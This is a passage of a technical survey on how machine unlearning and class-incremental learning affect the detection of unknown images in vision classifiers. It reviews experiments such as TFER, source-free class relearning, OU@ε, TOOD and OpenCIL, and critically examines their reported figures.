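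Comparing the methods with the reference is more informative. On CIFAR-100, all four methods gave lower probe accuracy than the reference, so the test shows no excess memory. On TinyImageNet, their accuracy was 24 to 27 points higher than the reference's, which suggests they kept much of what the original network had learned about the 20 classes. On CIFAR-10, only random labels and SalUn gave clearly higher accuracy than the reference.

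The surviving features could help a detector. If horses still form a cluster away from the other animals, a detector that scores images by their distance to the retained training images may reject horse images. But a probe would also find that cluster, which is evidence of incomplete forgetting, so rejecting the class conflicts with erasing it from the features.

Gao and colleagues tried to erase the class more thoroughly by forcing each class's weights in the last layer to equal its average feature vector, so that unlearning could not work by changing the last layer alone. Combined with UNSIR, this reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%, far below the reference's 77%. The network itself still classified 13% of the class's images correctly, and its accuracy on the retained classes was 91.8%. The same change did not work with random labels. Probe accuracy was 86%, and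 the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class was 81%.

After this kind of unlearning, plots of the features showed the forgotten class noticeably overlapping the retained ones. This overlap makes the forgotten class harder to recover, but probably also makes its images harder to reject as unknown.

### Relearning a class without its images

A linear probe needs labelled pictures of the forgotten class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* tests whether someone who has only the unlearned network, and knows which class it should have forgotten, can bring the class back. The attack keeps the network's features fixed and retrains the last layer on artificial feature vectors:

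1. Draw random feature vectors and let the last layer label them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors with the highest confidence under that label.
3. Take the vectors with the lowest confidence and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Train the last layer on both groups.

The low-confidence vectors don't have to resemble real images of the class, as long as they move the weights in a direction that works for those images. The table shows a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the forgotten class before and after the attack, for ten classes in each dataset. Bad Teacher trains the network to copy an incompetent network on forgotten images and the original network on the rest.

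| Network | CIFAR-10: before and after | CIFAR-100: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% → 32.7% | 0% → 46.7% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.01% → 23.1% | 0.2% → 69.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% → 33.2% | 1.0% → 75.0% |
| Boundary shrinking | 13.0% → 70.5% | 2.6% → 82.0% |
| Random labels | 12.8% → 71.6% | 2.7% → 81.9% |
| SalUn | 8.4% → 80.9% | 0% → 35.7% |
| DELETE | 0% → 95.2% | 0% → 61.4% |
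| Bad Teacher | 1.1% → 96.2% | 0% → 97.1% |

DELETE on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case of a class being recoverable although the model's accuracy on it was zero. The attack restored almost all of the accuracy on that class, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 95.0% to 90.8%. The attack also made a reference model, retrained without the class, recognise a third of the class's images, so only recovery beyond that level suggests a trace of the original training. Recovery after SCRUB did not clearly exceed the reference's on CIFAR-10 but far exceeded it on CIFAR-100, and SalUn showed the opposite pattern. A method that passes this test on one dataset may therefore fail it on another.

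*Source-Free Class Relearning* also reports that forgotten images had much lower confidence, on average, than correctly classified images of retained classes. A softmax threshold relies on such a difference, but an average does not show how many forgotten images would still pass. Image A, for example, would pass with 98% confidence regardless of the average for the other horse images.

Two methods for making a network forget the CIFAR-10 horse class left the features of horse images arranged very differently. Negative Gradient+ scattered the horses among several other classes, and the attack raised accuracy on them only from 0.1% to 11.0%. Bad Teacher left them in a tight cluster, and the attack raised accuracy from 0% to 99.8%. A distance-based detector would probably reject the clustered horses more easily, provided the cluster lies away from the retained classes, but it might accept many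 of the scattered horses as other animals.

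## Whether unlearning weakens the detection of other unknown images

Removing the horse class could also affect the detection of unknown images unrelated to horses. A bus is unknown both before and after the removal, but the edit may change the features or logits that led the system to reject it. *Don't Break the Boundary* (February 2026) appears to be the only published study that measures this effect directly. According to the paper, ordinary unlearning causes a "catastrophic loss" of the ability to recognise unknown images, which its proposed method, TFER, is meant to prevent.

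### The CIFAR-100 experiment

The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, chose 5, 10, 15 or 20 of its hundred classes at random, and removed them with gradient ascent, random labels or TFER. They tested how well their main detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, separates the retained classes from the forgotten ones and from five outside datasets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and three sets of scene photographs (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). They report results after 25 and 50 passes over the data.

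TFER, short for Total Free Energy Repulsion, trains the network with two losses. It scales each feature vector $u$ to length 1 and gives each class some typical directions, called prototypes. The logit $L_j(u)$ is higher the closer $u$ lies to the prototypes of class $j$. The *push* loss applies to forgotten images:

$$L_{\text{push}}(u) = \log \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{retained}} e^{L_j(u)}$$

This is the energy score over the retained classes, so lowering it makes a forgotten image look unknown. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the retained logits:

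$$\nabla L_{\text{push}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \nabla L_j \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{L_j}}{\sum_i e^{L_i}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a horse has a logit of 4 for "cow" and 0 for "bird". The weights are then 0.98 and 0.02, so training moves the photograph almost directly away from the cows. Once the two logits are equal, training moves it away from both classes equally. Gradient ascent tends to move the photograph towards the cows instead, because it raises the logit of the most similar class the most.

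The *pull* loss applies to retained images. It is a classification loss that keeps each image close to the prototype $p_y$ of its own class, with a temperature $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{pull}} = -\log \frac{e^{u \cdot p_y/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u \cdot p_k/\tau}}$$

TFER also limits what training can change. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to the network's last block and to the *projector*, the layers that produce the length-1 features. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, called a low-rank update. For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, a rank of 4 would leave 4,096 numbers to train instead of 262,144. TFER trains 0.24 million numbers, about 1% of the 21.6 million in the network, and takes 9 minutes.

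Each step of gradient ascent changes the forgotten class's logit by at most the step size. The paper's argument that gradient ascent is unstable because its gradients can grow without limit is therefore not quite right at the level of the logits. However, the change approaches its maximum as the predicted probability of the class falls towards zero, so training keeps changing the network after it has stopped predicting the class.

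### What happened to the outside images

The table gives AUROC and FPR95, in percent, after the removal of 20 classes with 25 passes.

| Unknown images | Original | Gradient ascent | Random labels | TFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.3 / 2.6 | 95.5 / 22.7 | 93.1 / 4.0 | 99.3 / 2.4 |
| Places365 | 80.9 / 68.7 | 79.6 / 73.1 | 79.9 / 70.4 | 81.5 / 67.7 |
| LSUN | 95.0 / 21.9 | 87.4 / 57.0 | 93.8 / 29.1 | 95.8 / 19.1 |
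| iSUN | 81.4 / 72.9 | 88.3 / 55.1 | 87.3 / 55.4 | 87.3 / 55.4 |
| Textures | 90.1 / 39.0 | 85.7 / 62.6 | 88.8 / 46.6 | 91.1 / 39.4 |
| Mean | 89.3 / 41.0 | 87.3 / 54.1 | 88.6 / 41.1 | 91.0 / 36.8 |

Gradient ascent lowered mean AUROC by only 2 points but raised mean FPR95 by 13 points. Detection became much worse on LSUN but better on iSUN, which the averages don't show. Accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 73.9% to 71.9%, so someone who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the damage.

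Unlearning with random labels left the mean FPR95 almost unchanged. Its AUROC of 93.1% on house numbers looks doubtful, because after 50 passes the same method had an AUROC of 98.8% with a similar FPR95. The printed value is still possible. An FPR95 of 4.0% means that at least 95% of known images score higher than 96% of unknown ones, so AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%. If the true figure were 98.8%, the method's mean AUROC would be 89.7%, slightly above the original network's.

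This comparison of the three methods uses mean FPR95 on the outside images and varies the number of classes and the length of training. The original network's mean FPR95 is 41.0% in every case.

| Classes removed | Gradient ascent: 25 / 50 passes | Random labels: 25 / 50 passes | TFER: 25 / 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.4 / 46.5 | 40.8 / 42.9 | 40.7 / 40.5 |
| 10 | 54.3 / 44.8 | 44.8 / 42.7 | 40.3 / 40.0 |
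| 15 | 54.4 / 53.9 | 45.5 / 42.9 | 40.5 / 41.2 |
| 20 | 54.1 / 56.8 | 41.1 / 39.1 | 36.8 / 36.3 |

Gradient ascent made detection worse in all eight comparisons, by about 4 to 16 points. Random labels changed it by less than 5 points in either direction, and TFER never made it noticeably worse.

### Whether the loss was catastrophic

The results in *Don't Break the Boundary* don't support its claim that conventional methods ultimately cause a model to "fail completely against unknown threats". Mean AUROC never fell below 86.2% with gradient ascent or 88.3% with random labels. A 13-point rise in FPR95 is not complete failure either, though it could still make a system unfit for use.

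Only the baseline labelled "Retrain" came close to failing, with a mean AUROC of 67.7% and an FPR95 of 74.0% after the removal of 20 classes. The researchers trained it from scratch but, unlike a usual retrained reference, gave it only as many passes as the unlearning methods. It classified just 30.8% of retained images correctly, and 40.1% when ten classes were removed. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, also removed ten classes from CIFAR-100, and their retrained ResNet-18 reached 76.3% on the remaining classes. A network that has barely learned the known classes will usually be poor at rejecting unknown ones, whatever data it has lost, so the 67.7% does not isolate the effect of forgetting.

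The "Retrain" results raise another doubt. They are identical in the 25-pass and 50-pass tables, although twice as much training should have changed them. The reported accuracy also falls from 48.1% to 30.8% as the number of removed classes rises from 5 to 20, even though the task becomes easier and the training set shrinks by only 16%. The paper's text gives the lowest accuracy as 32.5%, which doesn't match the 30.8% in the results.

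Some of the gradient ascent results in the 25-pass table look odd too. The rows for 10 and 15 removed classes agree to within 0.4 points on every measure, although they come from two separate edits. With ten classes removed, gradient ascent's FPR95 was 54.3% after 25 passes and 44.8% after 50, but the tables give no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the longer training helped or the difference arose by chance.

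The comparison with the original network has another problem, because the researchers probably tested that network with all hundred classes counted as known and the edited networks with fewer. Part of the difference between the networks may therefore come from the change in which classes counted as known. The original network's results on the outside images stay the same to within 0.1 points whichever classes the researchers removed. Some of these results should have changed if only the retained classes had counted as known.

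The iSUN results mostly fit this explanation. After 25 passes, none of the three methods improved AUROC on iSUN with five classes removed, but all three improved it by 6 or 7 points with 20 removed. The pattern is less clear after 50 passes, because random labels already improved it by 3 points with five classes removed. Some of iSUN's photographs of scenes may show CIFAR-100 classes such as "road", "forest" and "skyscraper". Accepting such an image is scored as an error even though it shows a known class. Removing that class would make the image unknown and could make it easier to reject.

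A rough correction is to use TFER's iSUN result for the original network too, which changes the original network's mean to 90.5% AUROC and 37.5% FPR95. With this correction, gradient ascent raised FPR95 by about 17 points instead of 13, and TFER's apparent improvement shrinks from 4 points to less than 1. TFER seems to have preserved detection, but there is little evidence of improvement.

The study also compares TFER with only two simple, ordinary methods. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods in *Deep Unlearn* and found that gradient ascent consistently did badly. They warn that comparing a new method only with gradient ascent and random labels is inadequate. Their warning applies here, although their tests removed scattered images rather than classes. SalUn, SCRUB, DELETE and boundary unlearning may affect outside images quite differently.

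*Don't Break the Boundary* does not list accuracy on the forgotten classes either, because it measures forgetting by rejection. An edit that causes little forgetting will usually do little harm, so a fair comparison would need equal amounts of forgetting. When Ha and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, random labels reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 17.9%. In the TFER study, a method with the same name left it at 75.4%. A method's settings can evidently affect the results as much as the choice of method.

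Raising the loss by gradient ascent does not always harm detection. *Unleashing Mask* raised the loss only up to a target value and improved detection on CIFAR-10. However, it did not remove any classes, so it shows only that moderate gradient ascent can be harmless.

### What protected detection in TFER

The researchers removed parts of TFER one at a time, using ten forgotten classes and 50 passes. The table gives the results in percent.

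| Version | FPR95, forgotten classes | Retained accuracy | FPR95, outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 83.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 |
| Full TFER | 39.2 | 74.9 | 40.0 |
| Without the pull loss | 54.5 | 74.8 | 40.9 |
| Without the push loss | 84.5 | 74.2 | 48.4 |
| Updating the last block only | 95.7 | 74.3 | 48.4 |
| Updating the projector only | 54.6 | 72.8 | 49.9 |

Without the push loss, the network continued training on the retained classes. It forgot nothing, yet FPR95 on outside images rose by 7 points. Further training can therefore weaken detection by itself, and some of the harm in other experiments may have the same cause. To isolate the effect of forgetting, an experiment needs a control network that gets the same amount of extra training without any forget set.

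The pull loss, which the paper credits with keeping the retained classes in place, changed results on outside images by less than 1 point and had almost no effect on accuracy, but it clearly helped in rejecting the forgotten classes. Changing fewer weights is not enough to protect detection either, because updating only one part of the network made detection worse than updating both. It is therefore still unclear what protected the detection of outside images.

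Before unlearning, the network already separated retained images from images of the classes due for removal with an AUROC of 85% to 88%. The detector had probably already dropped those classes from its stored statistics, because a detector that still counted them as known would score near 50%. Removing their class means may therefore achieve much of the separation without changing the network. TFER raised AUROC by only a further 3 to 7 points or so, although it roughly halved FPR95.

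A further experiment removed ten classes and then ten more. When the researchers trained the same low-rank correction again for the second group, FPR95 on the first group went back up to 84.0%, almost exactly the original network's 84.2%. The system had lost its ability to reject the classes it had forgotten earlier. To prevent this, they froze the first correction, added a new one, and penalised overlap between the two:

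$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert (A_t - A_{\text{ref}})^\top A_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F^2$$

Here $A_{\text{ref}}$ is a matrix from the earlier correction, and $A_t$ is the corresponding matrix for the new task. The penalty is zero when the new change is at right angles to the old matrix. With the penalty, FPR95 was 42.1% on the first group and 41.2% on the second.

Random labels gave 46.6% and 46.0% in the same experiment without any such safeguard, so a second removal does not necessarily undo the first. The result also conflicts with the paper's claim that TFER is stable without complex extra constraints. The experiment measured only retained accuracy and the rejection of forgotten classes, so it does not show whether repeated removals gradually weaken the detection of buses or house numbers.

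### Damage near the forgotten classes

All five outside collections in the TFER study mostly contain images that look very different from the known classes. Other research suggests that unlearning does the most harm close to the forgotten class, which Ha and colleagues call *over-unlearning*. They examined the 2%, 5% and 10% of retained images whose features were closest to the average of a forgotten class. Many methods kept a high overall accuracy on retained images but lost more accuracy on these similar ones. In the ten-animal example, removing horses would probably make the classifier worse at recognising unusual pictures of cows.

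Such local damage could also explain why gradient ascent changed FPR95 much more than AUROC. Suppose every known image scores higher than every unknown one, and an edit then lowers the scores of a tenth of the known images until they are distributed exactly like those of the unknown images. A lowered image then scores higher than an unknown one half the time, so AUROC falls only from 100% to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. But to accept 95% of known images, the threshold must be low enough to accept half of the lowered images, and it then also accepts half of the unknown ones. FPR95 therefore rises from 0% to 50%. The TFER tables do not show which retained images lost their high scores, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

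To measure over-unlearning without any retained data, Ha and colleagues proposed a quantity called OU@ε:

1. Alter each forgotten image slightly, by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value, in the direction that increases the original network's error.
2. Take the original network's probabilities for the altered image, delete those of the forgotten classes, and rescale the rest to add up to 1, which gives $q$.
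3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $q$ and the edited network's probabilities. It is zero when they are identical.
4. Average the result over all the altered images.

The main tests used $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The table gives averages over three runs for a ResNet-18. Spotter, the researchers' own method, trains the network to match $q$ on both the forgotten and the altered images, and also scatters the features of the forgotten class.

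| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed: OU@ε / retained accuracy | CIFAR-100, 10 classes removed: OU@ε / retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.238 / 94.7% | 0.255 / 76.3% |
| Negative gradient | 0.327 / 81.4% | 0.531 / 12.6% |
| Random labels | 0.156 / 91.4% | 0.445 / 17.9% |
| SalUn | 0.166 / 89.1% | 0.448 / 17.3% |
| DELETE | 0.122 / 94.0% | 0.241 / 73.5% |
| Boundary expanding | 0.096 / 93.5% | 0.004 / 76.3% |
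| Spotter, weak scattering | 0.014 / 94.0% | 0.017 / 76.2% |

The retrained reference does worse on OU@ε than most of the methods on CIFAR-10, and worse than DELETE, boundary expanding and Spotter on CIFAR-100. Yet it has the highest retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ties for the highest on CIFAR-100. A high OU@ε therefore shows only that a network differs from the original near the forgotten class, not that it has become worse.

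Like the total variation distance, OU@ε can penalise the right behaviour in an open-set system. If $q$ gives an altered photograph of a horse 98% for "cow" and 2% for "bird", a network that repeats this confident mistake scores zero, while one that gives both classes 50% gets a worse score of 0.18 (with natural logarithms). Direct tests on the neighbouring retained images, and on unknown classes that resemble the forgotten one, would better show whether unlearning weakens rejection.

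### Features after large removals from ImageNet

Distance-based detectors depend on the features, so changes to the features are indirect evidence about the rejection of unknown images. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested whether the features still separated kinds of object in other datasets. For each dataset, the researchers stored the features of 80% of the images with their labels, then labelled each remaining image by a majority vote of its five nearest neighbours. The table gives some results in percent.

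| Network | Accuracy on retained classes | Neighbour accuracy, household and office objects | Neighbour accuracy, bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Retrained reference | 75.6 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 76.9 | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| DUCK | 74.5 | 79.8 | 39.0 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 74.7 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.3 | 29.7 | 10.4 |
| Random labels | 13.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
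| SalUn | 19.1 | 38.5 | 8.0 |

Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn ruined the features, which would very probably make a distance-based detector less reliable too. But these networks also lost most of their accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the damage. The versions of these methods in this study trained only on the forget set, with nothing to preserve what the networks had learned about the retained classes.

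The pseudo-label method also used only the forget set but left the features almost intact. It gives each forgotten image the label of its most probable retained class, such as "cow" for a horse. This requires a much smaller change than a random label does, so it disturbs the network less. However, it also trains the network to classify horses as cows, which makes it a poor choice for rejecting the forgotten class itself. A method may therefore preserve the detection of other unknown images, such as buses, while weakening the detection of the forgotten horses.

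Even proper retraining lowered feature quality somewhat. Neighbour accuracy on birds fell by 6.5 points, which fits the earlier evidence that extra training classes improve the features. Pseudo-labels avoided this loss because they kept features that the original network had learned from the removed classes. An edited network might therefore reject other unknown images better than the retrained reference does, because its forgetting is incomplete. Whether unlearning counts as weakening detection then depends on which network the evaluator compares the edited one with, the original or the retrained reference.

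The choice of removed classes also matters. When the researchers removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in another dataset, the retrained network's features for that dataset differed more from the original's than after a random removal. Random removal usually leaves related classes behind, and the network can learn much the same features from these. Removing every bird class would probably make the network worse at rejecting an unknown bird than removing the same number of unrelated classes would.

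*Are We Truly Forgetting?* also found that several methods made most of their useful changes in the last layer. Editing only the last layer cannot alter the features, so a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score for an image of a bus stays the same if the detector keeps its stored data. The maximum logit and the energy score can still change because they are computed from the last layer's output. Unlearning may therefore harm one detector but not another on the same edited network.

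### Removing individual people's pictures

Deletion requests often concern one person's pictures instead of a whole class. Removing these pictures would test detection more cleanly, because the set of known classes stays the same. *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning* (Choi and Na, 2025) studied such removals in face classifiers that predict age, emotion, gender or several attributes at once.

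One reported failure of unlearning is called *correlation collapse*. A gender classifier may use hair length and facial structure, which also help identify a person. Unlearning methods that raise the loss on one person's pictures can damage these shared features, which weakens the link between the features and the correct labels for everyone.

The severity varied widely between tasks. Negative gradient training reduced the gender classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 17.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The age classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.8%. Yet in Choi and Na's plots of correlation collapse, the age groups form distinct clusters in the original network and much less distinct ones after negative gradient training. If they plotted the same network they tested for accuracy, its features changed considerably with almost no change in accuracy.

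Less distinct clusters would probably make a distance-based detector less reliable, since more unknown images would lie near some known class. Choi and Na measured accuracy and resistance to membership attacks but did not test unknown images. Their plots are a reason to test detection after deleting individual pictures, but they do not show whether it would get worse.

### What unlearning benchmarks measure

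The usual evaluations of unlearning would not detect a loss in the ability to recognise other unknown images. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) lists typical measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, the success of a membership inference attack, and the average gap between these results and those of the retrained network. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes the same practice in earlier work, along with attacks that try to restore the forgotten data.

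Cadet and colleagues' benchmark is among the most thorough. They removed a random tenth of the training images from five datasets, used two types of network and ten different starting points, and tried 300 combinations of settings per method. They judged each method by its speed, its resistance to membership attacks, its consistency, and how closely its accuracy matched the retrained reference. For accuracy, they add up the relative differences on the retain, forget and test sets:

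$$\text{deviation} = \sum_{D} \left| \frac{\text{accuracy of the edited network on } D}{\text{accuracy of the reference on } D} - 1 \right|$$

Cadet and colleagues do not define a measure of how well a network detects unknown images. If an edited network has the same three accuracies as the reference, its deviation is zero, however many unknown images it accepts.

Membership attacks do not test whether unlearning weakens the detection of other unknown images, because they compare forgotten images with unseen images that usually belong to the original list of classes. In the ImageNet study, gradient ascent scored 98 out of 100 on a membership test, close to the reference's 100, although its network classified only 11% of retained images correctly. The neighbour test in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* comes closer because it uses images from other datasets, but it measures how well the features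 sort those images into their own classes, not whether a detector would reject them.

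## Adding new classes without losing the ability to reject unknown ones

Suppose the owners of the ten-animal classifier later train it to recognise five kinds of vehicle, after deleting most of the animal pictures. Researchers call this *class-incremental learning* if the classifier must then choose among all fifteen classes without being told whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle. After this training, it should accept buses, which it used to reject, and still accept horses, but catastrophic forgetting can make it reject horses.

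### Two stages in numbers

After each stage, the owners test the system on the same 300 photographs, with the same threshold. The system accepts these numbers of images:

| Photographs | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 animals | 95 | 60 |
| 100 vehicles | 20 | 98 |
| 100 pieces of furniture | 10 | 25 |

After stage one, the system rejects 5 of 100 known images and accepts 30 of 200 unknown ones, including 10 of furniture. After stage two, vehicles count as known. The system now rejects 42 of 200 known images, and 40 of those 42 show animals. It also accepts 25 of 100 unknown images, all of furniture. It therefore accepts more furniture images than before, and the total number of unknown images accepted has fallen only because vehicles no longer count as unknown.

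With a lower threshold, the classifier would accept some of the animals it now rejects, but also more furniture. If the owners have only vehicle pictures left, they could use those to choose a new threshold. But to accept 95% of vehicles instead of 98%, they would have to raise the threshold, which could only increase the number of animals rejected.

The classifier may no longer be able to name some of the animals it rejects. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021) groups these forgotten images separately and examines whether detectors score them like known images, like unknown ones, or somewhere in between. Separating them matters because rejecting an image does less harm if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

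### Why older classes start to look unknown

Each training step on a picture of a bus raises its "bus" logit and lowers the others, including "horse". The weights are shared, so part of this change carries over to pictures of horses. Without horse pictures in the second stage, nothing pushes their "horse" logit back up.

ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, tracked a network as it learned CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each, using iCaRL, a method that replays stored images of earlier classes. For images of the first two classes, the average energy score fell from about 18 after the first stage to about 6 after the last. Unknown images scored between 6 and 8. AUROC for the first two classes fell by 35 points, although the network still classified most of their images correctly. An image is classified correctly as long as the right class has the highest logit, but the energy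 score falls when the logits fall, even if their order stays the same.

Detectors that store class means have a different problem, because the features of old classes can drift while the network learns new ones. A horse image can then lie farther from the outdated horse mean than an unknown image does. The means for the new vehicle classes are accurate, so the detector is biased towards recent classes, much as the logits are. Recomputing the horse mean would fix this, but that requires horse images.

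Distances can also become less useful even when old features hardly move. In the five-stage experiment, the median distance from an unknown image to its nearest known neighbour fell by about 28%, although the features of old classes had drifted little. ElAraby and colleagues call this *manifold crowding*, in which new classes fill regions of feature space that used to be empty. Some of the decrease would happen even with perfectly stable features, because more known classes give an unknown image more possible neighbours.

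### Replay, distillation and frozen features

*Replay* mixes stored pictures of old classes into each new stage. The training loss is a weighted average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{replayed}}$$

Replay trains the network to keep old logits high on images of old classes, but it may not remove its bias towards new classes. Suppose a network learns its last 10 classes after 90 others, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each new class then gets nine times the weight of an old one, which favours the new logits just as the nine-to-one imbalance between horse and goat pictures favoured "horse". BiC, another replay method, therefore adds a small layer that rescales the logits of new classes relative to old ones. Replay also requires permission to keep the old images.

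*Distillation* uses the network from the previous stage as a teacher and penalises the new network when its probabilities differ from the teacher's on the same pictures. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) does this with only the new pictures, so it needs no stored ones. However, if all ten animal logits fall by the same amount, the penalty does not change, but an energy score computed from those logits falls.

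Freezing the feature-producing layers prevents drift entirely, so stored means stay valid. But the network then cannot learn features for the new classes, so this approach usually starts from a network trained on a large, varied dataset. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, froze such a network and trained only a classifier and some small additional inputs, called prompts, without keeping any old images. Unknown images were still harder to separate from older classes than from recent ones, so freezing most of the network did not remove the bias.

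They use a classifier that responds to limited ranges of each feature, with narrower ranges for older classes. They also multiply the maximum softmax probability by a measure of how closely the image matches any of the stages learned so far. On photographs of 200 bird species, averaged over tests with 5, 10 and 20 stages, AUROC rose from 78.8% with an ordinary linear classifier to 84.4%, and FPR95 fell from 68.7% to 55.8%. More than half of the AUROC gain came from the classifier before they narrowed its ranges for older classes.

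### Refitting the detector after each stage

Whatever the training method, the owners can refit the detector at the end of each stage. They can choose a new threshold, recompute class means, rebuild a feature bank or reset the limit at which ReAct clips features. Refitting requires images of both old and new classes. Replayed images can work, but the network has trained on them repeatedly, so they may score higher than fresh images.

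ElAraby and colleagues' method, TOOD, corrects the energy score without retraining the network. It has three steps:

1. Compute a separate energy score $E_t$ from the logits of each group of classes $C_t$ that the network learned together.
2. Find the average $\mu_t$ of this score on stored images from that group, and shift the score so that every group has the same average as the newest one, $\mu_{\text{new}}$.
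3. Take the highest of the shifted scores.

$$E_t = \log \sum_{k \in C_t} e^{z_k} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{TOOD}} = \max_t \,(E_t + \mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_t)$$

Suppose the average is 6 for animals and 15 for vehicles, so every animal score goes up by 9:

| | Horse | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Animal score, vehicle score | 6, 2 | 3, 7 |
| Ordinary energy score | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Shifted animal score, vehicle score | 15, 2 | 12, 7 |
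| Corrected score | 15 | 12 |

The ordinary score ranks the unknown chair above the horse, and the correction reverses their order. This reversal happens only because the chair has a lower animal score than the horse. An unknown deer with an animal score of 6 would also rise to 15. The main experiments use a version of the correction that also adds half the gap between the two highest corrected scores.

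Averaged over all stages and classes on CIFAR-10, TOOD raised AUROC from 61.2% to 69.3% with a replay method called DER and from 67.2% to 71.6% with BiC. With iCaRL, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.5%, so the 35-point fall for the first two classes was an extreme case. With DER, maximum softmax probability reached 69.0% without any correction, so TOOD mainly repaired a weakness of the energy score there. A similar correction to distances lowered AUROC by 0.8 points.

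### OpenCIL, the 2024 benchmark

*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early large comparison of four learning methods and 15 detectors on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each dataset, the unknown images came from six outside collections, so they stayed unknown at every stage.

They found two errors that grew with the number of stages. The network gave images of old classes low confidence, so detectors rejected more of them, and it often gave unknown images high confidence for one of the newest classes. Learning ImageNet in smaller steps made detection worse. With iCaRL, AUROC averaged over the detectors was 69.1% when the network learned 200 classes at a time, 65.9% with 100 and 62.6% with 50.

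Miao and colleagues also tested a form of refitting. After each stage, they froze the network and trained a second classification layer, which they used only to detect unknown images. The original layer still classified the images, so accuracy did not change, and the next stage started from the original network. Their own version, BER, trains the second layer to give known images high energy scores and unknown ones low scores. It blends pictures of two new classes to imitate unknown images, and blends pictures of old classes with pictures of new ones to get more examples of the old classes.

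With iCaRL and ten stages of CIFAR-100, BER raised AUROC from 70.4% to 74.2% and lowered FPR95 from 83.7% to 78.9% compared with the ordinary energy score. But the lowest FPR95 of any ten-stage combination was still about 75% on CIFAR-100 and 87% on ImageNet, so BER's improvement would not make most systems reliable.

### The benchmark of December 2025

Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, covered many more learning methods. They divided CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 equal stages and combined 15 learning methods with 14 detectors. They also combined six of these methods with three kinds of training meant to improve detection and tested the results with the same 14 detectors, bringing the total to 462 combinations. All used a ResNet-32, and methods that replay images could store 2,000 of them. They repeated each experiment with three class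 orders.

The unknown images came from classes the network had not yet learned. With ten stages, 10 classes were known and 90 unknown after the first stage, while 90 were known and 10 unknown after the ninth. The test therefore changed as learning went on. A network trained at each stage on all the data so far provides a fair comparison, because its test changed in the same way.

The table gives results for ten stages, with maximum softmax probability as the score. Each cell shows accuracy averaged over the stages, followed by AUROC, both in percent. Outlier Exposure used 300,000 outside images, and PixMix blends training pictures with fractal patterns. DynamicER adds new parts to the network at each stage, and ER-ACE is a variant of replay.

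| Learning method | Ordinary training | With Outlier Exposure | With PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 76.3 / 74.5 | 72.6 / 76.9 | 77.3 / 76.5 |
| BiC | 62.0 / 64.7 | 55.9 / 72.1 | 63.2 / 67.9 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 / 58.3 | 66.5 / 60.8 | 64.0 / 59.9 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 / 62.8 | 24.9 / 55.2 | 62.0 / 65.7 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 / 65.5 | 50.7 / 66.1 | 55.0 / 65.8 |
| Simple replay | 54.4 / 64.8 | 54.1 / 71.7 | 56.5 / 68.0 |
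| LwF | 45.6 / 61.3 | 26.3 / 59.4 | 47.3 / 64.4 |

With ordinary training, AUROC was at least 9 points lower when the network learned in stages than when it used all the data so far. The gap usually grew with the number of stages. For simple replay, AUROC was 67.2% with 5 stages and 63.9% with 20, while the network trained on all the data stayed at about 74%.

Outlier Exposure raised simple replay's AUROC by 7 points with almost no loss of accuracy. It raised BiC's AUROC by slightly more but lowered its accuracy by 6 points. With either method, all 14 detectors had an AUROC above 70% after Outlier Exposure. The same training made iCaRL much worse at both classifying known inputs and rejecting unknown ones. PixMix was safer, since it improved AUROC for every method and lowered accuracy only for ER-ACE. Adding LogitNorm, which limits the size of the logits during training, helped simple replay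 but lowered BiC's accuracy by 24 points.

The simple detectors worked best across most learning methods: maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, and a score based on how evenly the probabilities are spread. With ordinary training, Gupta and colleagues found the best balance of accuracy and detection when they paired the maximum logit or energy score with ER-ACE, DER, simple replay, iCaRL, BiC or IL2M. These six methods keep images or statistics from earlier stages, and IL2M uses its stored statistics to correct the bias towards new classes.

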